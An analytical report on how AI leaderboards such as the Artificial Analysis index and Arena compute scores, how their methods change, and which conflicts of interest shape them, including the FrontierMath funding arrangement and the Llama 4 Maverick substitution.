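Gemini 3 Pro went from three points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 to one point behind. Only the tests had changed, so a buyer who had chosen Gemini in December for its higher score would have had no reason to regret the choice in January.

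In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the index again, raising the weight of tasks in which models act as agents from 25% to 34%. In September it dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which the best models scored close to the maximum, and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. A second update that month added AutomationBench-AA and Terminal-Bench 4.0.

In October, version 5 added FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science. It replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond, revised two other tests, and dropped GDPval-AA, SciCode (scientific programming) and AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents). Artificial Analysis had put the share of the index that rests on private questions or answers at 45% for version 4.3. That share rose to 60% in version 5.

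Version 5 made open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, look much weaker. Under version 4.3, the best of them was three points behind the leader. Under version 5, Artificial Analysis put Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were still to be released, at 46, or 12 points behind. Kimi scored 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra. The new tests may well have exposed a weakness that easier ones had missed. But plotting the two versions on one chart would wrongly suggest that open models had suddenly fallen behind.

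Choosing harder questions can by itself widen the gap between models' scores. For the CritPt component, Artificial Analysis took a set of 70 physics problems and removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. Suppose two of those models solve 52 and 48 of the 70 problems (invented numbers), scoring 74% and 69%. On the remaining 40 problems, they solve 22 and 18, scoring 55% and 45%. The gap between their scores nearly doubles, although the difference is still four problems.

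Weights can reorder models too. In October, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench-Science but lost to it on FrontierCode and HLE-Diamond. Suppose a research laboratory doesn't need a model for software projects or exam questions and moves the weight of both to Terminal-Bench-Science:

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Official weight | Laboratory's weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
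| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46 | 42 | 15% | 0% |
| HLE-Diamond | 68 | 64 | 10% | 0% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59 | 63 | 15% | 40% |
| Official total | 58 | 57 | | |
| Laboratory's total | 59 | 60 | | |

The laboratory's totals are approximate because they are calculated from rounded scores. Neither set of weights is more correct. The official weights are reasonable for a buyer with no particular job in mind, but most buyers have one, and they will usually learn more from the component scores than from the total.

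Frequent revisions also make the index hard to use for tracking progress over time. Claude Opus 5 led it with 63 points in August and Claude Opus 5.5 led it with 58 in October, but that doesn't mean the newer model is worse. The website Globaia stopped using the index for its chart of the AI race because version 5 rescored only the newest models. It switched to the Epoch Capabilities Index, for which Epoch AI uses models scored on several tests to estimate how difficult each test is, then fits one capability score per model. This method works better when tests are added or dropped, and Epoch publishes a 95% range for each model, though earlier scores can still shift when it adds new data. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index in October to track progress over time.

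### What the hallucination rate divides

AA-Omniscience is a test made up of short factual questions about law, health, business, software and other fields. The model can't search for answers, and the prompt tells it to answer only if it is confident, because saying nothing is better than being wrong. A grader marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

From these counts Artificial Analysis calculates three figures:

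- Accuracy = correct / all questions
- Net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions
- Hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, which also include those it answered partially or not at all. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* described it as a share of all answers. That can't be right, because one model in the article had 54% correct answers and a hallucination rate of 88%, which add up to more than 100%. A rate of 88% on the other 46% of the questions means that the model gave wrong answers to about 40% of all the questions.

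A model can therefore know more and still have the worse rate. In the results published as Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. The missing figures follow from the published ones, give or take a point or two:

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 68 | 59 |
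| Incorrect | 22 | 5 |
| Partial or not attempted | 10 | 36 |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Fable answered nine more questions correctly than Carbon and 17 more incorrectly. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A quiz writer who checks every fact might prefer Fable, and a pharmacist with no time to check should prefer Carbon. The net score gives right and wrong answers equal weight. If wrong answers counted three times as much, Fable's score would fall to 2 and Carbon's only to 44.

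The rate can even rise while the number of wrong answers falls. Suppose an old model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and leaves 30 unanswered. Its rate is 30/60, or 50%. Its successor gets 70 right and 20 wrong, and leaves 10 unanswered. The successor makes fewer mistakes, but its rate is 20/30, or 67%. The number of wrong answers per 100 questions is a better comparison, and a reader can get it by subtracting the net score from the accuracy.

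A model also gets some credit for refusing to answer. Jackson and colleagues acknowledged that a model that refused every question would have had a net score of zero, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they tested. In the index, accuracy counts for 10% and the absence of hallucination for 5%, so that model would collect five points. No real model came close, since every one attempted at least 42% of the questions.

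The test measures recall without tools. A model with web access may do much better, and a low rate here is only indirect evidence that the model won't invent a clause when it summarises a contract.

### Speed and price

Artificial Analysis publishes several measures of speed and price that are easy to confuse. Artificial Analysis defines them roughly as follows:

| Measure | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
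| Time to first token | Seconds between sending a request and receiving the first piece of output |
| Time to first answer token | Seconds until the answer itself begins, after any reasoning |
| Output speed | Output tokens divided by the full duration of the request |
| Price per token | The provider's listed rate, with separate rates for input, cached input (text processed in an earlier request) and output |
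| Cost per task | The average price of all the tokens a model uses on one index task |
| Time per task | The average number of tokens it writes on one index task, divided by its output speed |

A reasoning model can have a short time to first token and still keep the user waiting for an answer. If it starts after half a second and writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning at 100 tokens a second before its answer, the user waits 20.5 seconds for the answer to begin.

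Definitions also change between versions. Since 3 November 2026, output speed has included the wait for the first token. A model that waits five seconds and then writes 1,000 tokens in ten seconds now gets 67 tokens a second, rather than the 100 it would get if only the writing time counted. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* listed the model Mercury 2 at 939 tokens a second in July, which can't be compared with a figure from December.

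Prices have the same problem. To give one price per token, Artificial Analysis assumes that customers use seven cached input tokens and two new input tokens for each output token. An older definition on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis assumed three input tokens for each output token and ignored the cache. Take two invented models, with prices per million tokens:

| | Cached input | Input | Output | Price at 7:2:1 | Price at 3:1 |
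| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | $0.50 | $5 | $25 | $3.85 | $10.00 |
| Model B | $3 | $3 | $12 | $3.90 | $5.25 |

A is slightly cheaper than B under the current formula but costs nearly twice as much under the old one. The current formula roughly matches the usage of agents that reread the same files all day. A company that sends each document once and asks for a long report should calculate its own costs.

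Some price differences don't appear in either formula. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI charges twice as much for input and 1.5 times as much for output when a request to its GPT-5.6 models exceeds 272,000 input tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rate at any length. The longest single prompt in the Artificial Analysis speed test has about 100,000 tokens, which is too short to trigger OpenAI's higher rates.

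Cost per task is more useful than price per token because it accounts for how many tokens a model produces. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol scored three points lower than Claude Opus 5.5 but cost $1.27 per task, compared with $10.04 for Opus. These costs are averaged using the index's weights, so long agent tasks dominate them, and a company that asks short questions would pay far less per task than either figure. Time per task is an estimate that excludes the time spent running tools.

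### How the speed test works

Every six hours, Artificial Analysis sends the same set of prompts to every endpoint it measures. The prompts cover four workloads: single prompts of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, and a multi-turn agent task. The company takes the median result for each workload in each run, averages these medians over five days, and then averages the four workloads to get the headline speed.

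If an endpoint can't take one of the workloads, perhaps because the prompt is too long for it, the average covers only the rest. That can produce a misleading order. The numbers here are invented:

| Tokens per second | 1,000-token prompt | 10,000-token prompt | 100,000-token prompt | Agent task | Headline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Host A | 120 | 100 | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| Host B | 110 | 95 | Not measured | 85 | 97 |

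Host A is faster on every workload that both hosts ran, but Host B has the higher headline speed because it skipped the slowest workload. A reader can avoid mistaking B for the faster host by looking at the chart for the workload that most resembles their own.

Failed requests count as zero speed, but the median speed hardly changes if one request in ten fails. Artificial Analysis publishes the error rate separately, and for a company whose customers are waiting, that rate may matter more than a small difference in speed.

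Load affects the result because a host usually handles many requests at once, and each may get slower as more arrive. Artificial Analysis tests with several requests in parallel to imitate this. But it runs the test four times a day, so it can miss a short slowdown at the busiest hour.

Artificial Analysis sends all its speed-test requests from one Google Cloud region, us-central1 in the United States. Hosts with servers nearby have an advantage, especially in time to first token, so a buyer in Frankfurt or Singapore may find that a different host is faster. The company lists this as a limitation and is considering other locations.

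Quantisation, storing a model's weights at lower precision, is harder for a customer to notice. It reduces the computing a model needs, so the model runs faster, but it may also make the answers worse. A host can therefore move up a speed ranking by serving a poorer copy of the model. Artificial Analysis requires hosts to confirm the precision on request, and measures the accuracy of different hosts' copies of some popular open-weight models. It also forbids hosts from giving its test traffic special treatment, and checks for this by comparing its main account with accounts it opens as an ordinary developer would. A speed figure for an open-weight model is of little use until the buyer has checked that the same host's copy is accurate.

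Reasoning effort mostly changes how many tokens a model writes, so it can multiply the time and cost of a task even if the number of tokens per second stays the same. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 29 index points between its lowest and highest settings under version 5, and GPT-6.1 Sol gained 20. An advertisement could truthfully combine the score from the highest setting with the price from the lowest. Readers should check that the score, speed and cost all come from the same setting.

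Hosts use these rankings in their publicity. In February 2024 Groq, which runs models on chips of its own design, announced that Artificial Analysis had doubled the axis of a chart to fit Groq's results. Groq's endpoint for Meta's Llama 2 70B had reached 241 tokens a second, more than twice the speed of other hosts. That was a real advantage for anyone who wanted quick replies from that model, but the test did not measure the quality of Llama 2's answers or how fast Groq would run a different model.

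### The same test with a different setup

Two evaluators can also get different results from the same model and the same questions. Surge AI, which made GDP.pdf, sends each document to the model's provider as a PDF file. Artificial Analysis extracts the text itself and sends it with images of the pages, so that differences between providers' document readers don't affect the score. It also uses a different grader. Both methods are defensible, but Artificial Analysis warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

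The choice of setup can change a model's score by more than the gap between competing models. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's newest set of puzzles, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026). *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, also by Mowshowitz, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, nearly nine points higher than Astra.

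The 100% is a valid result, and it matters to a company whose engineers will build similar software around the model. It doesn't show that Astra is better than Fable at these puzzles, because Fable's 79% came from the standard setup. The two models' standard results give a fairer comparison.

### What it costs to check a score

A full evaluation for the index takes about 6,400 attempts, 4,000 of them at short questions. Claude Opus 5.5 costs an average of $10.04 per task. If the short questions cost almost nothing and the other attempts all cost the same, that average implies about $13 for each of the others, or roughly $30,000 for the whole evaluation. The true figure could easily be half or double that, since an office project may cost much more than a physics problem. The same method gives about $4,000 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Neither figure includes the cost of the graders or the computers the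 agents work on.

A university department or a medium-sized company could afford to check one model. Repeating the evaluation for the ten leading models, each at several effort settings, would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and few organisations other than developers and well-funded evaluators would spend that much on a check.

Even with enough money, an outsider can rerun only GDP.pdf, HLE-Diamond and the two Terminal-Bench tests, which together make up 40% of the index. Artificial Analysis has also published Stirrup, the software it uses to run agents in many of its tests. The other 60% of the index depends on private questions or answers, so outsiders have to trust that the questions are good and that Artificial Analysis graded the models' answers properly.

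Public samples offer a partial solution. Artificial Analysis released some of the AA-Omniscience questions and compared 86 models' results on them with their results on the private ones. The correlation was 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points. Artificial Analysis had selected the public questions to match, so close agreement at launch was to be expected. But anyone can now run the public set cheaply and check whether a new model's score is plausible. If a model later did much better on the public questions than on the private ones, that would suggest its developer had trained on them.

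## Who pays and who owns the evaluator

Outsiders can rerun only part of the Artificial Analysis index and see only a fraction of Arena's votes, so they have to trust the firms for the rest. AI developers are among the firms' main customers, and some of the firms' investors also own shares in developers.

### Arena

Arena relied on grants and donations until 2025. Its supporters included Google's data-science site Kaggle, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and Together AI, which hosts open models, according to *LM Arena, the organization behind popular AI leaderboards, lands $100M*. LMSYS's *Donations* still lists Google Cloud, Kaggle and a16z as sponsors, though that money also supports the group's other projects.

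LMArena's founders had not settled on a business model when they started the company in April 2025. It expected AI companies to want neutral evaluations "to speed up model development", and began selling them five months later.

| Date | Event | Amount raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | Seed round, led by a16z and the University of California's investment arm | $100 million | $600 million | None from evaluations |
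| September 2025 | AI Evaluations, the first paid product | | | |
| January 2026 | Second round, led by Felicis and the University of California | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million (December) |
| June 2026 | Revenue announcement | | | $100 million |
| October 2026 | Third round, led by Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Over $100 million |

The first valuation comes from Bloomberg Law's *Group Behind Chatbot Arena Raises Funds for $600 Million Startup* (2025), the second from a press release by LMArena (2026) and the third from *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Annualised revenue projects a recent period over a whole year, so the June figure means Arena was taking in about $8 million a month, not that it had already earned $100 million. Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, told users in *$100M in eight months* that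 Arena had "built a durable business". But The Next Web reported that he also acknowledged that the income depends on how much customers use the service and isn't recurring.

AI Evaluations gives customers more detailed results than the public sees. In its launch announcement, LMArena offered in-depth evaluations based on visitors' feedback, representative samples of that feedback, and committed delivery dates. TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026), which summarizes an interview with Angelopoulos, compares the product to a "full body scan" of a model, with separate results for mathematics, coding, following instructions and longer conversations. A developer can see where its model loses battles and read some of the conversations to find out why.

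Arena charges customers more as they use more battles, votes and prompts, according to Sacra. A developer that tests ten private variants would therefore normally pay more than one that tests a single model, which gives Arena a financial reason not to discourage private testing.

The public leaderboard, the battles and access to the models remain free. Arena also promised to evaluate every publicly released model by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest", to reserve a sizeable share of its sampling for public and open models, and to offer flexible prices to non-profits and teams with open-weight models. These commitments are useful, but a developer with more money can still buy more feedback.

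Arena's January press release named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with. The Information listed those three and Microsoft as customers. TechCrunch's podcast episode *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry* raises the question of whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is a conflict of interest. The episode's description calls the ranked companies Arena's "backers", but the published investor lists don't include OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so the word presumably refers to customers and perhaps to Google's early donations.

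Arena hasn't said in these announcements how much each customer pays. Sacra infers from how fast Arena grew that the early revenue came from a few large accounts. That is plausible, since a company selling $50,000 contracts would have needed 2,000 to reach $100 million in under a year. More sales to buyers of AI would make Arena less dependent on developers, and a16z's *Investing in LMArena* describes plans for private arenas for regulated industries.

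Several of Arena's investors also own stakes in companies on its leaderboard. Lightspeed, which took part in the first two rounds and helped lead the third, led a $3.5 billion investment in Anthropic in March 2025. Khosla Ventures has been an investor in OpenAI since 2019. a16z led a 2023 round for the French developer Mistral and has also invested in OpenAI and xAI. Salesforce Ventures, which joined Arena's October round, has invested in Anthropic. In its announcements of the first two rounds, Arena named the investors but didn't mention their stakes in developers.

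### Artificial Analysis, Design Arena and Scale AI

Artificial Analysis has a more mixed business. A subscription for a small organisation costs $417 a month per person, or about $5,000 a year, and includes reports, data exports and a feed for the customer's own software. Large organisations negotiate a price and can also get workshops, advice and custom benchmarking, according to the company's price list.

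In Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast interview, founders George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith said they also run private tests for companies that build AI and want to understand their own products. "No one pays to be on the website," Hill-Smith said. According to the price list, providers can't pay for results or methods either. The founders didn't say how much of their income came from AI companies and how much from subscribers. The split matters because a misleading ranking costs subscribers money but may benefit a developer.

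AI Engineer's *Artificial Analysis* records that the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross provided the firm's seed money. In mid-2025 both men took senior jobs working on AI at Meta. If they kept their shares, they owned part of a firm that ranks their employer's models. The results show no obvious sign of favouritism. In early November 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder ranked lower on the Artificial Analysis index than on Arena's text leaderboard, though a single model is weak evidence.

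Design Arena depends more heavily on developers. Sacra estimates that the company had reached $60 million in annualised revenue by July 2026 with about ten employees. It had announced only $7.9 million of outside investment, in a round led by Index Ventures. The site is free to use, and Design Arena sells the preference data from users' votes. Leading developers buy this data, as well as private evaluations, launch-day testing support, and analysis of a model's weaknesses. Sacra thinks a few of them supply most of the revenue, so losing one or two could seriously damage the company.

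Scale AI supplies training data, sells evaluations to developers and publishes leaderboards. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's work on AI. Scale helps write tests for Meta's rivals, so Meta could learn about hidden questions before they do. There is no public evidence that it has. An Anthropic model led HLE-Diamond, which Scale helped to make, in October 2026, but a leak could still have raised Meta's score by a few points without putting it first.

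OpenRouter takes 5% of what its customers spend on models and had reached $50 million in annualised revenue by March 2026, according to Sacra's *Arena owns model feedback loop*. This makes it less dependent on fees from developers, but gives it an interest in customers spending more.

### How OpenAI paid for FrontierMath

The best-documented conflict of interest among these organisations concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Epoch paid mathematicians to write the problems and told them not to discuss the questions or solutions by email, so that AI companies couldn't find and train on them. Epoch's announcement didn't mention that an AI company was paying for the work.

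Epoch AI described the arrangement only later, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Nat Friedman had funded a pilot. OpenAI then commissioned 300 problems, which it owned. It had access to the problems and to all the solutions except those for a set of 50, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the score, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

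Epoch also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before the November announcement and got an answer shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI presented its o3 model and said the model had scored 25% on FrontierMath. The previous best was 2%. That day Epoch added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for "their support in creating the benchmark". Epoch still didn't say that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the solutions.

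The issue became public in January 2025 through *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. It complained that many of the people writing problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data. He called this a mistake and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians, but not all, that an unnamed AI company was funding the project. It conceded in a later statement that the contract had never prevented it from telling all of them that much.

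Besiroglu also said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems. The agreement was verbal, and several readers asked Epoch to get it in writing. A contributing mathematician doubted that a written promise would help much, because outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI was keeping it and developers sometimes train on test questions without noticing.

A developer can also benefit from a benchmark without training on it. If it has the questions and answers, it can test hundreds of experimental models and keep only the training methods that raise the score. A rival that has to ask Epoch for each result can't do this. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3, and it may not have had the problems long enough to do so. But the arrangement gave it an opportunity that no other developer had.

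The held-out problems were supposed to provide an independent check. Besiroglu's reply suggested that this set was ready, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's 25% score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test. Under the final plan, OpenAI would receive the 50 held-out problems without their solutions.

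If a model scored 25% on the 250 problems for which OpenAI had the solutions, its score on the other 50 could differ by about 13 percentage points by chance alone. Comparing the two scores would therefore expose a model that had memorised most of the answers, but could miss a smaller advantage.

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and reported a score of about 10%, which showed that Epoch was willing to publish a result that embarrassed its sponsor. The result doesn't mean the December score was false, because the released version was a different model, used less computing power and was tested on a partly different set of problems.

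Epoch promised to publicly disclose industry funding and data access, and to tell future contributors about both before they took part. It has since disclosed its arrangement with OpenAI when reporting FrontierMath results, and has withheld from OpenAI some of the problems in the benchmark's hardest tier, which OpenAI also paid for. These changes make the conflict of interest easier to see, but OpenAI still had access to many of the questions used to test its models and its competitors' models.

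It probably didn't have to pay much for that position. A reader of the LessWrong post used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million, assuming about 1,000 problems. With 300 problems, the same method gives roughly $200,000 to $1.1 million. A small organisation may accept unfavourable terms for an amount that is trivial to a large developer.

### What each kind of dependence could distort

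The most obvious risk of charging developers is that a paying customer gets a better score. Nobody has publicly shown that Arena, Artificial Analysis or Design Arena sold one. Paying Arena also doesn't guarantee a high rank, because OpenAI was a customer and its GPT-6 Astra ranked 36th on the text leaderboard in early November 2026.

Arena could also favor its customers without changing any vote, through its rules on sampling, private tests or the removal of old models. This would be harder to test for. Comparing customers with non-customers wouldn't show whether it happens, because the largest developers are more likely to be customers and also tend to have the best models. Researchers would need to know who paid how much and when, then check whether Arena treated a developer differently after it became a customer.

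Arena could favour developers that share its investors. Suppose a fund owns 10% of Arena, worth $310 million at the October valuation, and 0.5% of a $300 billion developer, worth $1.5 billion. A launch that raised the developer's value by 5% would earn the fund $75 million, nearly a quarter of the value of its Arena stake. To act on this interest, the fund would have to influence Arena's staff, and Arena's investors might disagree about which developer to help because they back competing ones.

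Investors' possible access to private results may be a bigger problem than their influence. Arena sees how voters respond to unreleased models weeks or months before the public does. An investor that also backs a developer could use that information to learn how well a competitor's model is doing. There is no public evidence that this has happened either. Arena could reduce the risk by adopting and publishing a rule against sharing private results with its board and investors.

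Helping developers improve their models creates a different conflict, because LMArena is then helping them prepare for a test whose results it publishes. In January 2026 LMArena wrote that AI labs "need actionable feedback on how to improve their models". In LMArena's earlier seed-round announcement, Bucky Moore of Lightspeed, one of its investors, described Arena's data as indispensable to how leading developers improve their products.

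Buying preference data from an evaluator should raise a developer's scores on that evaluator's leaderboard more than it improves the developer's models for everyone else. A developer that buys Design Arena's data can train a model to produce the colours and layouts its voters like. The voters may then prefer the new model without anyone falsifying anything. But a company whose customers have different tastes would see less improvement than the ranking suggests.

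*The Leaderboard Illusion* provides experimental evidence of this effect. Training models on more Arena data greatly increased their win rate on a test built from Arena-style prompts, without a similar gain on a test of general knowledge. The experiment doesn't show how much commercial customers have gained, and some of the increase in win rate may be real progress in answering the questions people ask. Still, it is stronger evidence than any that scores are sold or that investors interfere.

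Evaluators also need developers' goodwill. Felicis, an Arena investor, writes that people visit the site for free access to the newest models, "often before broad release". If a leading developer stopped providing its models, Arena would lose visitors as well as a customer. Artificial Analysis needs early access to publish a score on launch day. The podcast transcript suggests that it pays for some test runs and gets a discount or free access for others. A full evaluation of an expensive model can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so free access is a substantial favour.

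An evaluator in this position might delay a bad result, describe it gently or accept a developer's conditions. In the clearest example here, Epoch accepted OpenAI's secrecy condition for FrontierMath. Money and goodwill both played a part, and they affected what Epoch told the public but not, as far as is known, any score it calculated. A developer can have this influence without threatening anyone if the evaluator is unsure whether it will get the next model early.

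### Why the firms say they can't be bought

The firms respond that a ranking known to be for sale would be worthless. Arena's position, as summarised by TBPN Digest, is that selling first place, even for nine figures, would destroy the company's value. Hill-Smith says of Artificial Analysis that there is "no use doing what we do" without independence. In its October funding announcement, quoted in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena said that the world needs a neutral third party and presented itself as one.

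This is a good argument against an openly corrupt deal. Suppose a developer had offered Arena $100 million for first place in January 2026, when the company was worth $1.7 billion. If exposure would have wiped out that value, the owners should have refused unless they thought the chance of exposure was below about 6%. The chance would surely have been higher, because employees would have known, competitors would have had strong reason to investigate, and a model that voters didn't like would have looked odd in first place.

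Having several large customers that compete with one another also gives an evaluator a commercial reason to treat them equally. If it favoured Google, it would risk losing OpenAI and Anthropic. Hill-Smith said that developers accept anonymous checks of their models because each wants to be sure that its rivals can't manipulate the results.

That reason no longer applies when the customers want the same thing. All the leading developers might welcome generous limits on private testing, or a test on which every new model improves. None of them would complain, and small developers would have less influence. The leaderboard could then rank the largest companies' models fairly against each other but overstate how good they all are.

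The argument is also weaker for small favours that have an innocent explanation, and most of the distortions that would worry a careful reader are of this kind. Suppose a customer worth $10 million a year asks for a change in the sampling rules. If it came out that Arena had agreed to please the customer, Arena could say the new rules were better anyway, and might lose only 1% of its $3.1 billion valuation, or $31 million. On these invented figures, Arena would gain by agreeing unless the chance of exposure was above about one in three.

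Lost trust would not necessarily ruin a firm, either. Arena's valuation rose more than fivefold in the 17 months after *The Leaderboard Illusion* criticised its treatment of large developers. Investors may have thought Arena had answered the criticism well. They may also have noticed that visitors come for free models and developers for the visitors' feedback, and that neither group needs the public ranking to be perfectly fair. Epoch's reputation also survived the FrontierMath affair, partly because Epoch admitted its mistake.

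An evaluator can also survive more mistakes when its customers and readers have few real alternatives. The Next Web reported that Yupp, a rival to Arena, had shut down. Artificial Analysis is an alternative for many purposes, but not for a developer that wants millions of ordinary people to vote on its unreleased model.

Finally, someone has to be able to find the distortion. Most outside research on Arena has used data that Arena released, and in February 2026 Arena (2026) began offering academics up to $50,000 per project, with possible access to more data. Arena says it welcomes work that "rigorously examines existing approaches", and it may well pay for useful criticism. But researchers who depend on Arena for money and data are in much the same position as Arena, which depends on the developers. Credit-rating agencies made the same argument about their reputations before the 2008 financial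 crisis, but still gave high ratings to bad mortgage securities.

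## Which model was tested, and on what terms

A developer that can choose which version of its model an evaluator tests can get a flattering score without paying or pressuring the evaluator. How much choice the developer has depends largely on how the evaluator gets the model.

### Four ways to get a model

An intermediary can download a model's weights if the developer has published them, or pay to use a public endpoint as any customer would. The developer may also grant access before release, or set up a private endpoint, an address that only the intermediary can use. Early access often comes through a private endpoint, but the developer could keep that endpoint open after release.

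Each route leaves the developer in control of different things, including the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message:

| Route | Timing | Version | System prompt | Withdrawal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open weights | Developer controls only the release date | Fixed once published | Evaluator or host chooses it | Impossible, because copies remain |
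| Public endpoint | Developer controls only the release date | Developer can change the model behind the name | Evaluator writes one, but the developer can add hidden instructions or filters | Possible, but customers lose the model too |
| Early access | Developer decides when testing starts | Developer can later release a different one | Developer may ask for a particular one | Possible before the test is finished |
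| Private endpoint | Developer decides when it opens | Can differ from what customers get | Developer can add one unseen | Possible without affecting customers |

Early access is common. By 27 April 2025 Arena had run more than 300 pre-release tests, compared with about 400 tests of public models.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. The launch text, quoted by Willison (2025), advertised the model's performance relative to its cost and mentioned "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score placed the experimental version second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

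Meta had optimised the experimental version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, for conversation, and in battles it gave expressive answers full of emojis. People could not download this version, and those who tried the released model soon noticed that its answers were written differently.

Arena then tested the released version, Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the models above it, most of which were already fairly old. The Decoder also notes that the scores were often close together, so a fall of 30 places sounds worse than it was. Still, people who downloaded Maverick had no reason to expect the performance Meta had advertised.

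Meta had partly disclosed the difference, since the word "experimental" appeared in both the launch text and the model's name on Arena. But the launch text combined one model's cost with another's score, and many readers understandably took them for the same model.

In a statement on 8 April, also quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". It said Meta should have made it clearer that the model had been customised to appeal to voters. Arena published the results of more than 2,000 battles for people to inspect, and promised to test the released version of the model and update its rules.

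Arena was also partly to blame. The May 2024 version of LMSYS's policy, first introduced that March, already limited the leaderboard to models that outsiders could use. The experimental Maverick seems not to have qualified, unless Meta was also running it in one of its own products. The policy also didn't require developers to confirm that the model they submitted was the one they would release.

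The substitution was easy to expose because Maverick's weights were public. If Meta had offered the model only through its own endpoint, it could have quietly switched to the experimental version once people complained, and users would have had no fixed copy to compare. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Meta had tested 27 private variants before the launch, so it had many versions to choose from.

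### What Arena now requires

Arena changed its rules in stages. The mid-2025 version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* added a requirement that companies building a service on other developers' models disclose those models and keep the service unchanged while it was on the leaderboard. From 15 June 2025, Arena kept a public list of models it had retired from battles. Its policy of 30 April 2026 requires developers to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are the same.

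| | 2024 policy (text of 31 May) | Policy of 30 April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which models can be listed | Open weights, public API (an endpoint for software) or public service | The same, plus early releases on Arena |
| Confirmation that the tested and released models match | Not required | In writing, for early releases |
| Public release | Before listing | Before listing or, for early releases, within two weeks of the score |
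| Minimum access | Two weeks on Arena after listing | 30 days |
| Advance notice of a public model's score | One day, if the developer asks | No such right |
| Penalty for ending access too soon | None specified | Removal until Arena can test the model again |
| Results for unreleased models | Private | Private |

Under the 2026 policy, a developer can have Arena test an unreleased model under a code name. Arena gives each such model its own label and collects votes until the score settles or the developer withdraws the model. It then shares the result privately with the developer and takes the model off the site. Arena won't pause or stop a test of a public model, and it publishes the score when the test ends.

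A developer that wants a public score before its model is generally available must also let visitors choose the model by name in Arena's direct chat and promise in a public post to release it within two weeks of the score. It must confirm in writing that the model on Arena is identical to the one it intends to release. If it misses the deadline, releases a different model or cuts off access within 30 days, Arena removes the entry until it can test the model again.

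These rules would have made the Maverick substitution a clear breach, but they leave gaps. The written confirmation applies only to early releases on Arena. A developer that tests a model under a code name and later sells it through an API doesn't have to sign anything, although Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. The confirmation is also a promise about the developer's intentions, and the policy doesn't explain how Arena would discover that the released model was different.

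Voters and customers may also get the same model with different system prompts, because the April policy lets a developer choose one when Arena tests a public model. Suppose the developer's prompt asks for warm, detailed answers with plenty of headings, while customers who use the API get the model with no system prompt. The two groups would see different answers, and tone and formatting can help win votes.

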